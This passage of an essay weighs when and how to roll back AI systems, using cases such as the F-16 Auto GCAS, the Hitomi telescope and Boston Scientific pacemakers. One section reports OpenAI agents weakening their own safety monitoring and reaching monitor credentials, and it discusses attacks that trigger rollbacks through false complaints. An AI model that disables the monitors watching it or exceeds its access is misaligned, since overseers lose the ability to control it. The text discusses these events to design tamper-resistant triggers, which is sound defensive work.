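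Privacy protections slowed the search. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its engineers have limited access to conversations, particularly those users have not reported as feedback. Engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. A company that wants to protect privacy and still find faults quickly has to make reporting easy, because the conversations users choose to send in may be its best evidence.

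### How often an alarm is right

Even a good monitor can be wrong most of the time if real faults are rare. Take a monitor that catches 95% of faults and raises false alarms on 1% of days, in a system that has a real fault on one day in 200. In 200 days, it will raise an average of 0.95 correct alarms and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 1.99) = 32%

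or about one in three. Catching every fault would raise this only to 33%. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on about one day in 1,900, or once in five years.

Requiring two monitors to agree is often easier. If each has the same error rates and they err independently, both will flag 90% of faults, and 98% of their joint alarms will be correct. JPL requires such agreement for some spacecraft alarms, but this works only if the monitors use different evidence and the software checks both. The software on the Hitomi space telescope, for example, did not use the Sun sensor to check the telescope's orientation.

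An alarm that is right one time in three may still justify a rollback. Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, H the harm from waiting if the fault is real, and C the cost of an unnecessary rollback. Reverting is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If waiting through a real fault does nine times as much damage as an unnecessary rollback, the operator should revert whenever p, the probability of a real fault, is above 10%. If the two do equal damage, the operator should revert only when p is above 50%, and otherwise investigate first. The operator therefore needs to estimate the damage from each mistake as well as the monitor's error rates.

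This calculation leaves out the possibility that frequent false alarms will lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off, and so miss real faults. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, report that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable terrain warning systems that give too many unnecessary warnings.

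### A late trigger that saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes control only when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In many of these crashes, the pilot has passed out in a tight turn, become disoriented, or concentrated too hard on a target.

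Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three rules that guided its design, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not endanger the pilot or the aircraft.
2. **Do not impede.** It must not interfere with the mission. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains that pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons and keep close formation.
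3. **Avoid collision.**

Because avoiding collisions is the system's lowest priority, the engineers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes if preventing them meant disturbing normal flying. Most safety monitors are designed with the opposite priorities.

The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

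The last moment to revert depends on the time left before impact rather than on height. An aircraft 300 metres above flat ground has 30 seconds left if it is descending at 10 metres a second, but only 1.5 seconds at 200 metres a second. Earlier systems used height, so they gave unnecessary warnings in low flight.

To find out how late the system could wait, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. The engineers call the time between that point and the latest possible recovery the nuisance budget. If pilots pull up 6.5 seconds before impact, and the aircraft can still escape as late as 5 seconds before impact, the engineers have a 1.5-second window for the trigger. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It requires at least one control input to reach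 its maximum before the aircraft is closest to the ground, because the system acted too early if a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough.

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably as of an earlier date.

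One of those pilots was a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from impact when it recovered. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two more cases from 2020, in which the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the manoeuvre and helped to pull up, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have pulled up too late on their own.

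Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. This trust matters because pilots can switch the system off. Too much trust would also be a problem, since a pilot who expects a rescue may fly more recklessly.

The saves are good evidence that a late trigger can work, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone. But a list of saves does not include unnecessary activations in service or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The often-quoted 98% success rate is a design figure, based on how many past accidents the system should have been able to prevent.

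Unlike a chatbot, Auto GCAS also deals with a danger that instruments can measure. Engineers can calculate the last moment at which an aircraft can still escape, but no such moment exists for a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot over several months. An unnecessary pull-up also lasts seconds and affects one pilot, while an unnecessary rollback can last days and affect every user. An agent that is about to delete a database is more like the F-16, because a program can recognise the command and stop it just before it takes effect.

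### Who may decide to revert

When no instrument can measure the danger, a person has to decide whether to revert, and that person will usually feel pressure to wait. A rollback hurts the company immediately and visibly, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and falls mostly on users. The engineers who understand the new version best are often the ones who built it, and they may sincerely expect to fix the problem by tomorrow.

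A threshold agreed before release reduces this pressure, because nobody yet knows whose work it will affect. The developer could decide, for example, that the rollout will stop if complaints stay above 1.3% for two days. Lonkar requires trial releases to have a person with explicit authority to stop them. Recording every later change to a threshold, and the reason for it, also helps prevent a team from quietly loosening it after a few false alarms.

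The default response to an alarm matters as much as the number. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to find a reason to stop the evaluation. If the alarm had stopped it automatically, the agents would have been inactive while staff looked for a reason to restart it. Automatic stops are easy to justify for an internal test because stopping one disrupts little, but withdrawing a model from millions of customers is much more disruptive.

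A developer can deal with this difference by matching each response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm could freeze a rollout at its current share of users, which causes little disruption and is easy to undo. A full rollback could require a second, independent alarm or a named person's decision. It also makes sense to let many people pause a system but only a few restart it. A mistaken pause is then a brief inconvenience, and no single engineer can quietly cancel a justified one.

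Thresholds cover only problems that someone has listed in advance. The failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model were not on its list, so staff who notice something unexpected need the authority to act before any threshold is crossed. This will lead to some unnecessary pauses when staff are mistaken.

### Attacks on the trigger

An attacker may want a system to revert. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, warns that safe mode often disables nonessential protections, so the spacecraft may accept commands it would normally reject. An attacker who can provoke a fault can put the spacecraft into that weaker state. SPARTA recommends keeping encryption and authentication on in safe mode, and storing the safe configuration in memory that software cannot modify.

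AI systems have similar weaknesses. An older model may lack protection against attacks discovered since its release. If a surge of complaints can trigger a rollback automatically, an organised group could send false ones to bring the older model back. A group that only wanted disruption could set off so many false alarms that the operator turned the monitor off. Developers can limit the risk of restoring a vulnerable model by testing every fallback version against current attacks and keeping newer safety filters in place when they restore older weights. They can limit the effect of false complaints by counting only those from established accounts and requiring different kinds of evidence before a rollback.

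The model can also interfere with the trigger, even without hostile intent. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Axios reports that during the events around the Hugging Face breach, agents also gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

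The trigger should therefore run where the model it monitors cannot change it, under separate accounts whose passwords the model cannot read. The monitor should also have to send a signal at a fixed interval, such as every minute, and the system should pause when the signal stops, so that disabling the monitor also stops the model's work. The system will then also pause whenever the monitor crashes by itself, and the operator has to include these pauses in the total number of false alarms.

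### The figures that would settle the dispute

Operators could partly answer whether to trust an alarm or a person by publishing how long each trigger takes to detect a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Either figure is misleading without the other. For example, in Singh's simulation with 50 records a day, the population stability index raised an alarm every day, so it would have detected any fault on the first day.

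Reports of past incidents show how long some faults went undetected, but they include only faults that somebody eventually found. Operators can get better figures by planting faults in a test copy of the system and concealing them from the people and software that monitor it. If a trigger catches 59 planted faults out of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. False alarms take longer to measure. To show with the same confidence that they occur on fewer than one day in 100, the operator needs about 300 days without one.

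The same trials could compare automatic monitors with staff and users. If the monitors found planted faults in a chatbot sooner, with no more false alarms, there would be a strong case for letting them start a rollback. If staff kept finding serious faults the monitors missed, developers would do better to invest in more testers and give them the authority to stop a release.

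## Whether the fallback works when it is called on

Some engineers argue that simple fallbacks are dependable because little in them can go wrong. In Sha's formula, a program with a tenth of the complexity is much more likely to run without failing. Critics reply that a fallback is idle most of the time. Its parts age, people change the system around it, and nobody notices the damage because nothing depends on the fallback yet. Engineers call such a hidden defect a dormant fault.

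Sha's formula describes a program as written. It does not account for what later happens to the settings, power and measurements the program relies on. These failed in a Japanese space telescope and in a family of pacemakers.

### The loss of Hitomi

Hitomi was an X-ray telescope that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched on 17 February 2016. Japan spent 31 billion yen on it, or about $280 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. It broke up 38 days after launch, when its safe mode made it spin faster. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened on 26 March, in Japanese time:

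1. Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes and corrected their small errors with a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. After a turn towards a new target, the software restarted this correction, which always produced a large estimate of the gyroscopes' error for a short time. Star readings normally brought the estimate down. This time the star tracker dropped out almost at once, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour.
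2. From about 4:10 am, the software therefore calculated that a steady satellite was rotating. It used the reaction wheels to cancel the false rotation and so created a real one.
3. The star tracker recovered about four minutes later, but the software rejected any star reading that differed from its own calculation by more than one degree. An error of 21.7 degrees per hour adds up to one degree in under three minutes, so the software discarded the correct readings.
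4. Magnets on the satellite normally removed excess momentum from the wheels, but they worked only if the software knew which way the satellite was pointing. By about 10 am the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds (Nms) of momentum, close to their limit of 120.
5. When the wheels passed the limit, the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters had the wrong settings and pushed the wrong way. At about 10:40 the solar panels and an extended instrument bench broke off.

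JAXA received no data from the last step, so it worked out what happened by simulation. It calculated that the panels would break at their base at a rotation rate of about 150 degrees per second, which roughly agrees with what observatories saw from the ground.

The satellite's Sun sensor could have ended this sequence hours earlier. At the last contact, the side that should have faced the Sun to within 30 degrees was pointing about 123 degrees away from it. But the sensor was accurate only to 20 degrees, and the project team worried that it would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations. They instead had the software check the Sun's direction using its own estimate of the satellite's orientation, so the check had the same error as that estimate.

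People on the ground missed the problem too. The star tracker had misbehaved 19 times since launch, and the team went ahead with observations before they had finished adjusting it. On 26 March, stations in Spain and Australia received abnormal power and temperature readings three times, but staff were using those contacts only to measure the orbit and were not monitoring the data.

The late trigger also determined which fallback Hitomi used. According to JAXA's analysis, an alarm from the Sun sensor would have started a different safe mode, which controlled the satellite with its wheels instead of its thrusters. That mode would also have switched to the spare computer and cleared the false estimate.

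### Six wrong signs

Before launch, engineers checked the thruster settings by simulation. The settings had to change in orbit because Hitomi extended a six-metre bench carrying some of its instruments, which changed its mass distribution. On 25 February, JAXA and the company supporting its operations decided to update the settings to match the thrusters' actual performance as well. None of the operating documents described this task.

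The settings included a table of 24 numbers that determined how long each of four thrusters fired to produce a given turn. The program that calculated the table gave some of the numbers as negative, but a second program needed them to be positive, so an operator had to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator, who had used both programs but had never done this job, left the minus signs on six numbers. Neither program had a manual, because developers had built them for their own tests.

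JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect. Suppose the software wants to slow a spin, and thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 units of time:

| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time with the wrong signs | Time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them, which normally removes firings that would cancel out. Here the smallest time is −100, so subtracting it adds 100 to every thruster's time. Thrusters 1 and 3 then fire and push the satellite further in the direction it is already turning. A check for negative firing times would have caught the mistake, but the subtraction turned them into times that looked valid.

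The support company had a simulator that could have revealed the error. One operator asked another to run it, but did not mention that the new thruster settings needed checking. Nobody verified the result, and JAXA did not confirm that anybody had. Staff had rehearsed the first day in orbit and normal operations, but never a change of settings. They sent the new settings to the satellite on 28 February. Because Hitomi normally turned using its wheels, the fault stayed hidden for 27 days.

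JAXA's new rules require a simulator or comparable test for any control settings that engineers did not verify before launch. When star readings are unavailable, an independent measurement, such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels, should determine whether a satellite enters safe mode.

Hitomi's fallback had a hidden fault that a person introduced on a particular day, and a test that day could have found it. The fault did not come from disuse. Those who trust simple fallbacks might argue that a safe mode with no adjustable settings would have avoided this error. Fixed settings would also have been inaccurate, because Hitomi's mass had changed, but they would probably have done far less harm than thrusters firing in the wrong direction.

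### A pacemaker fallback that nobody could reverse

The ACCOLADE pacemakers' Safety Mode uses a few fixed settings, which is close to what advocates of simple fallbacks recommend. It injured patients even though it mostly worked as its designers intended.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces the problem to variations in how workers assembled some batteries, which led to an unexpected concentration of lithium salts. This could leave too little electrolyte between the electrodes and raise the battery's impedance, or internal resistance. The voltage a battery loses under load is the current multiplied by this resistance. If a pacemaker's radio draws 5 milliamps, for example, a resistance of 20 ohms lowers the voltage by 0.1 volts, while 200 ohms lowers it by 1 volt.

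When the voltage fell too low, the pacemaker reset itself. Three resets within 48 hours put it into Safety Mode. FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* warns that Safety Mode is irreversible, so the patient needs an operation to replace the device.

These pacemakers reset because the radio needed more power than the battery could supply. A permanent switch to Safety Mode makes sense when a broken computer causes the resets, but here the computer was sound and the switch did not fix the cause. Safety Mode ran on the same weak battery and drained it faster because its pulses were stronger. A pacemaker due for replacement normally has three months of power left, but Boston Scientific warned that one in Safety Mode might not last that long.

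The fixed settings are most dangerous for patients whose hearts hardly beat without help. These patients may faint or die if chest-muscle signals make the pacemaker withhold its pulses. Doctors cannot reliably identify who is susceptible by asking patients to tense their muscles in the clinic. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (August 2025) cites a study by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers had entered Safety Mode had a major complication, a category that ranged from near-fainting to death.

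Even surgery to replace the pacemaker is riskier when the device is in Safety Mode. The electrical tools that surgeons use to seal blood vessels can make the pacemaker withhold pulses. Pacing also stops when the surgeon lifts the device out of the body, because its metal case is part of the circuit.

About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode happened during clinic appointments, while staff were reading data from the pacemaker by radio. A routine check meant to detect failures could therefore cause one, although medical staff were present when this happened.

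### Two attempts at a repair

Boston Scientific's first recall, in December 2024, covered about 13% of ACCOLADE pacemakers, all built before September 2018. The FDA had received reports of 832 injuries and two deaths. The company advised doctors to replace at-risk patients' pacemakers once the battery had four years or less remaining.

In August 2025, Boston Scientific released software intended to make most of these operations unnecessary. The software tests the battery every day, warns the doctor when impedance rises, and turns off the wireless radio before it can cause resets. By then, the company had counted 1,360 switches to Safety Mode due to the battery among about 1.84 million devices, or 0.07%. For the worst-affected models, it estimated the lifetime risk at 3.27%.

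A month later, a second *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) from Boston Scientific described two faults in the repair. The software left some automatic radio signals on, and these could still trigger Safety Mode. A magnet near the pacemaker could also cause the battery test to give a false alarm and turn off the wireless link used for remote monitoring. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) notes that only remote monitoring or a clinic visit can reveal that a pacemaker is in Safety Mode, so patients who lost the link could find out only at a clinic visit. Australia's regulator, the TGA, describes a third fault, in which the battery test could freeze until the next clinic check.

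Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), sent in March, announced new software that corrects these faults. The latest recall covers more than 1.4 million devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again*. The August notice had predicted normal battery life for pacemakers that avoided Safety Mode, but the March letter gives a 7.6% chance that a pacemaker with the larger battery type will need early replacement because its radio has switched off. These devices lose an average of 10.9% of their expected life.

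FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* adds that equipment used in the clinic can still put some patients' pacemakers into Safety Mode, and that the company is working on another update. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. These figures do not separate harm that occurred in Safety Mode from operations to replace the pacemaker, and the company describes early replacement as the most common outcome.

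Safety Mode started and sent out pulses after years of disuse, so disuse does not explain these injuries. Its designers built it to take over when the computer failed, but it was triggered by a failing battery, in some patients who could not tolerate its settings. Checking every month that Safety Mode still started would have found nothing wrong.

### How long a hidden fault lasts

For faults that do appear with time, engineers can estimate how often a fallback will be broken. Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a rate of λ per year, and a test every τ years finds and repairs them. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λτ. On average it arises halfway between them and lasts for half the interval, so the fallback is broken for a share of the time equal to about

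λτ / 2

If the fallback develops one hidden fault every five years, λ is 0.2 per year. It will then be broken about 10% of the time with yearly tests (0.2 × 1 / 2) and about 0.8% of the time with monthly tests. If the main system needs its fallback twice a year, the fallback will be broken when needed about once every five years with yearly tests and once every 60 years with monthly tests.

The rule overestimates the share of time the fallback is broken when the intervals between tests are long, because a fallback that is already broken cannot break again. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). If nobody tests the fallback for ten years, it will be broken for an average of 57% of that time.

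More testing does not always help. Suppose each test takes the fallback out of service for two hours. Daily tests would make it unavailable for 8% of the time, much worse than monthly ones. If d is the length of a test in years, the total unavailability is about λτ/2 + d/τ, which is lowest when

τ = √(2d/λ)

In this example, that is about 17 days. A test can also do damage, as ACCOLADE's clinic checks did. If one test in 200 leaves the fallback broken, say because a technician forgets to reconnect it, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the unavailability, however often the fallback is tested.

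Frequent testing helps much less than it seems to if the test misses some faults. Suppose a monthly test finds 80% of faults, and the rest go undetected until a full test every five years. The fallback is then broken about 10% of the time, no better than with one full test a year. For example, a monthly check that a backup model's server responds would not reveal that the model gives nonsensical answers.

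The formula also assumes that faults arise at random times, whereas Hitomi's was introduced by a change. A monthly test could easily have missed that fault, which lasted 27 days. Suppose a company updates its AI system 50 times a year, and one update in 50 breaks the fallback. With one such fault a year, monthly tests would leave the fallback broken about 4% of the time. If the company tests the fallback before each update goes live, it can catch these faults before anybody is exposed to them. Systems that change often therefore need tests before each update as well as on a regular schedule.

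### Keeping a fallback in working order

The most direct way to test a fallback is to use it. A company could move a small share of its users to the previous version for a day every month, and move everyone once a year. This tests the staff as well as the software, because it shows whether the person on call has the right passwords, whether the instructions are up to date, and how long the switch takes. The company has to accept that some users will get worse service for a day.

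Some fallbacks are too dangerous to test in use. Nobody can test Safety Mode in a patient, because the patient would then need surgery. Engineers have to test an identical device on a bench or use a simulator. A simulator can be misleading if it leaves out something important, as it did with Jäger and colleagues' robot.

A planned rehearsal also starts from a healthy system, while a real fallback often starts during a failure. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault, comes closer to real conditions. On a ground copy of the Hitomi satellite, engineers could have entered a false rotation rate and checked whether anything detected it. For a pacemaker, a resistor between the battery and the circuit could imitate high impedance. For an AI agent, a team could cut the network connection or cancel the agent's passwords halfway through a task. The method tests only faults that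 somebody thinks of, but it can reveal a fallback that depends on the part that has failed.

Running the fallback in parallel reveals many faults within minutes. The fallback receives the same live inputs as the main system and calculates its own answers, but nobody acts on them. In the invented hospital with the insulin model, this would have exposed version 1's problem with the new glucose units in March, two months before anybody needed that version. Parallel running does not test the switch to the fallback, and it cannot show how patients would respond to the fallback's doses, because they receive the main model's.

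If parallel running is too expensive, the team can retest the fallback after every change to the main system. This has to include changes to sensors, data formats, thresholds and permissions, because people who alter these may not know that the fallback uses them. An automatic rule works better than relying on memory. For example, the release software could block each update until the fallback has passed its tests with the new configuration. On Hitomi, such a rule would have replaced a spoken request between two busy operators.

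Testing cannot compensate for a part that the fallback shares with the main system. Suppose 5% of the main system's failures also disable the fallback, because both use the same power supply or login service. With monthly tests, the fallback will fail about 5.8% of the time when needed, mostly because of the shared part. Weekly tests would lower that only to about 5.2%. The money would be better spent on a separate power supply or a login that works when the main service is down.

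The last kind of upkeep protects the stored copy of the fallback. In its guidance for spacecraft, the Aerospace Corporation calls for safe mode to load from a "gold" image, a controlled, tamper-resistant copy of the software and settings. Before using the image, the spacecraft should confirm that it came from an approved supplier and that nobody has altered it.

Developers usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code, and a digital signature on the original code shows who approved the file. This check detects damage and sabotage, but not mistakes in the original contents. Hitomi's thruster table, with its six wrong signs, would have passed every time if an operator had approved it with a digital signature.

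An image that nobody can modify also becomes outdated. Hitomi's engineers had reason to change their settings, and doctors might have been able to help some patients if Safety Mode had been adjustable. But people can make mistakes with any setting they can adjust. A reasonable compromise is to keep each image fixed but let engineers replace it with a complete new one that has passed all the tests, and to keep the old image until the new one has proved reliable.

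### Whether an old AI model is ready to return

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. This matters for rollback because a developer that deletes a model's weights cannot recover exactly the same model by training again. But to serve an old model to users, the developer also needs servers with enough memory, software that can run the model, its original settings, and safeguards that work with it.

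Anthropic explained at the time why it still retires models. The cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A developer therefore has to choose how ready each old version should be:

| Readiness | What the developer maintains | What may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Archived | The weights | Current software may be unable to run them, and no servers are set aside |
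| Restorable | The weights, matching software and settings, and a procedure that staff have tried | There may be too few servers, and safeguards may be out of date |
| In partial use | A version that serves some real requests every day | It may fail under the full load |
| On standby | Enough running servers for all users | It costs almost as much as a second service |

The fallback needs intact weights, software that runs, enough free servers and working safeguards, and each of these can fail separately. If each has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

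A fallback model also depends on the software that runs it, which is easy to overlook because developers keep rewriting that code to suit new chips and new designs. In 2025, one such rewrite made Claude sometimes discard its most probable word, even though its weights had not changed. An old model running on today's code could likewise have a fault that it never had when it was in service. To check for this, the developer can save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, along with the probability it gave each word, and compare them with new answers after every major change to the code. Small differences are normal, because different chips round numbers differently.

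Keeping the current safety filters after rolling back to an older model helps protect that model against newer attacks, but the filters and the older model have never been in service together. For instance, a classifier trained on the new model's answers might miss harmful answers that the old model words differently. The developer has to test the combination in advance because there will be little time to do so during an emergency.

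The old models that Anthropic uses to answer Claude Fable 5's flagged requests are in a much better position because they receive requests every day. A broken server or a mismatch in data formats would soon become obvious, which answers much of the criticism that fallbacks decay through disuse. But daily use does not show that the fallback could take over completely. In Fable 5's early weeks, the fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions, so if it suddenly had to handle all of them, its load would be at least 20 times as high.

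A realistic drill for an archived model would start from the stored copy, with staff who did not set it up. They would verify the file, load it onto current servers, compare its answers with saved ones and test it against recent attacks. They would then raise its traffic to the level of the real service, and record how long each step took. For a large model with a file of 2 terabytes, the first step alone would take one server about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second.

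### Measuring decay

The two sides make different predictions that operators could test. If fallbacks decay through disuse, those idle for a year should fail much more often than those used within the past month. If simplicity protects them, idle time should make little difference, and complicated fallbacks should fail more often than simple ones whether or not people use them.

Operators could compare these groups by holding unannounced drills and pooling the results. If recently used fallbacks fail in 1% of drills and those idle for a year fail in 10%, about 100 drills in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single operator would struggle to run that many, but an industry body or a regulator could collect them within a year or two. An operator drilling one system monthly would need about 25 years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the fallback's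 failure rate is below 1%.

The results would need to include how much the surrounding system had changed since the last successful test. A fallback that has been idle for a year has usually also been through a year of updates, so a simple comparison could make idleness look like the cause of faults that came from the updates. Operators also need to record what happened after the switch. Safety Mode would score well on a measure that counted only whether the fallback started, even though about half of the at-risk patients in Caughron and colleagues' study had major complications.

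If fallbacks fail more often the longer they sit idle, even when nothing has changed, operators should test them on a fixed schedule and keep them in partial use. If most failures follow updates, operators should concentrate on testing the fallback before each release. If most fallbacks start correctly but are wrong for the situation, more frequent tests will not help, and engineers will have to reconsider which faults should trigger each fallback.

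## Whether restoring the model restores the system

A rollback can go as planned and still leave much of the damage in place. Some engineers want snapshots to cover the model's memory, files and settings as well as the model itself, so that restoring a snapshot should return the system to a tested state. Others reply that a deployed system changes things outside any snapshot, such as bank accounts, other companies' software and people's habits.

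*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, separates what an agent knows from what it has changed. An agent's knowledge is data, so software can always restore it to an earlier point. Its changes to the outside world may or may not be reversible, depending on the action. Few researchers have worked on either kind of reversal. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works they coded (6%), including systems that can only correct a stored fact.

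### Memories that outlive the version that wrote them

In the invented hospital, the restored insulin model used notes from the faulty version. The obvious remedy is to restore the memory along with the weights. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes software that can restore an AI agent's memory. It stores a snapshot of the whole memory each time the agent saves something, and a user can ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier snapshot.

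This also deletes everything correct that the agent has learned since then. The hospital might lose two months of accurate notes on how patients responded to treatment. It could instead label each note with the version that wrote it and delete only the faulty version's notes, but this works badly once software has merged notes into summaries. If the faulty version wrote 10% of the notes and each summary draws on 20 notes at random, then 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of the summaries contain something from it. Engineers would have to rebuild the summaries from the remaining original notes, if anyone kept them.

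A fault can return long after a rollback if the next model is trained on old logs. If a developer trains it on last quarter's conversations, the training data will include the faulty version's answers unless somebody removes them.

Sometimes people want an agent to keep one memory after a rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, so that it doesn't try the same approach again. But the lesson may also be wrong, because it comes from the agent whose reasoning has just failed.

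Restoring only part of a system can be worse than restoring none of it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they are clean. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the record, the agent may release the malware as verified software.

Researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems that save and restore agents, then returned each run to a randomly chosen checkpoint, or saved state. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the restore left out internal state that mattered to the task. In 28%, it combined pieces of state from different moments. Only E2B, which saves a virtual machine's files and memory together, had neither problem.

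The researchers counted any mismatch that could have changed a task's result, so the rates probably overstate how often a restore does real harm. But they built a working attack from each of the 30 problems they sampled. E2B's result supports the engineers who want larger snapshots, at least for everything inside the machine.

### Parts tuned to the newer version

Machine learning systems are hard to restore piece by piece because their parts depend on one another. Sculley and colleagues' *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) calls this "entanglement" and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, the model may come to use all its other inputs differently. People also create dependencies when they adjust other software to suit a model's output.

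Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a million payments a day. Version 1 scores 1% of them above 0.7, and staff review those 10,000 payments. Version 2 gives lower scores overall, so the bank lowers the cut-off to 0.5. Version 2 then proves faulty, and the bank restores version 1 but leaves the cut-off at 0.5. Version 1 works just as it did before, but it scores 4% of payments above 0.5, so staff now receive 40,000 payments a day and cannot keep up.

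Restoring the old cut-off would solve this, if somebody remembers to do it. But a rollback checklist can't include programs that use the model's output without its developers' knowledge. Sculley and colleagues warn of such programs, which they call "undeclared consumers".

If six parts of a system have each changed once, there are 2^6 = 64 ways to combine the old and new versions. If the parts changed one at a time, users have had only seven of those combinations. Restoring the model alone then produces one of the 57 they have never had, unless the model was the last part to change.

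A developer can avoid untested combinations by releasing all the parts as one numbered set and rolling back the whole set together. The rollback also removes every unrelated improvement made since the earlier set, including security fixes.

### Users who have adapted

Users also get used to a particular model version. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how unhappy many users were to lose it. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports complaints about broken workflows and the loss of "AI friends".

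Within a day, OpenAI promised to let paying Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o and to watch how much they used it when deciding how long to offer older models, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025). GPT-4o was back by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that removing the older models so abruptly was "a mistake".

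OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

The removal in August 2025 was part of an upgrade, but a rollback can also take away a version that people have come to rely on. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, so few people could have come to rely on it heavily. A faulty version that had been in use for six months might be much harder to withdraw. The developer can offer both versions for a while if the fault is mild, but may have to withdraw the faulty one despite the disruption if it is dangerous.

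An old version can also become less safe as users adapt to its replacement. Suppose a newer chatbot always warns about dangerous combinations of medicines, and its users stop checking for themselves. If the developer restores an older version that often omits the warning, many users will not start checking again.

### Choosing a snapshot after bad data

A system that learns in use may have learned from bad data long before anyone notices. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users taught it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A week later, Microsoft accidentally switched it back on during testing, and it posted inappropriate messages again.

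Restoring Tay to its pre-launch state would have lost only one day of learning, but the same users could have corrupted it again just as easily. Microsoft needed to change how Tay learned before it could safely release any version again.

The choice is harder when a fault stays hidden. Suppose harmful data enters a system on day 10, and its operator notices on day 40. If the operator saves a snapshot at the end of each day, the latest clean one is from day 9, and restoring it loses 30 days of good learning. With weekly snapshots, the latest clean one is from day 7, which loses 32 days. If the operator deletes snapshots after 30 days, the oldest one left is from day 10 and already contains the bad data. An operator therefore has to keep snapshots for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed.

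Often nobody knows when the bad data arrived. The operator can narrow this down by testing the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to search 40 daily snapshots. This works only if the test detects the fault reliably, and a fault that grows gradually may be too weak to detect in the early snapshots.

Retraining can save much of the good learning. The operator starts from the day 9 model and trains it again on the later data, after trying to filter out the harmful records. Suppose the later data contains a million records, 10,000 of them harmful, and the filter removes 95% of the harmful records but also 2% of the good ones. The operator then retrains on about 970,000 good records and 500 harmful ones.

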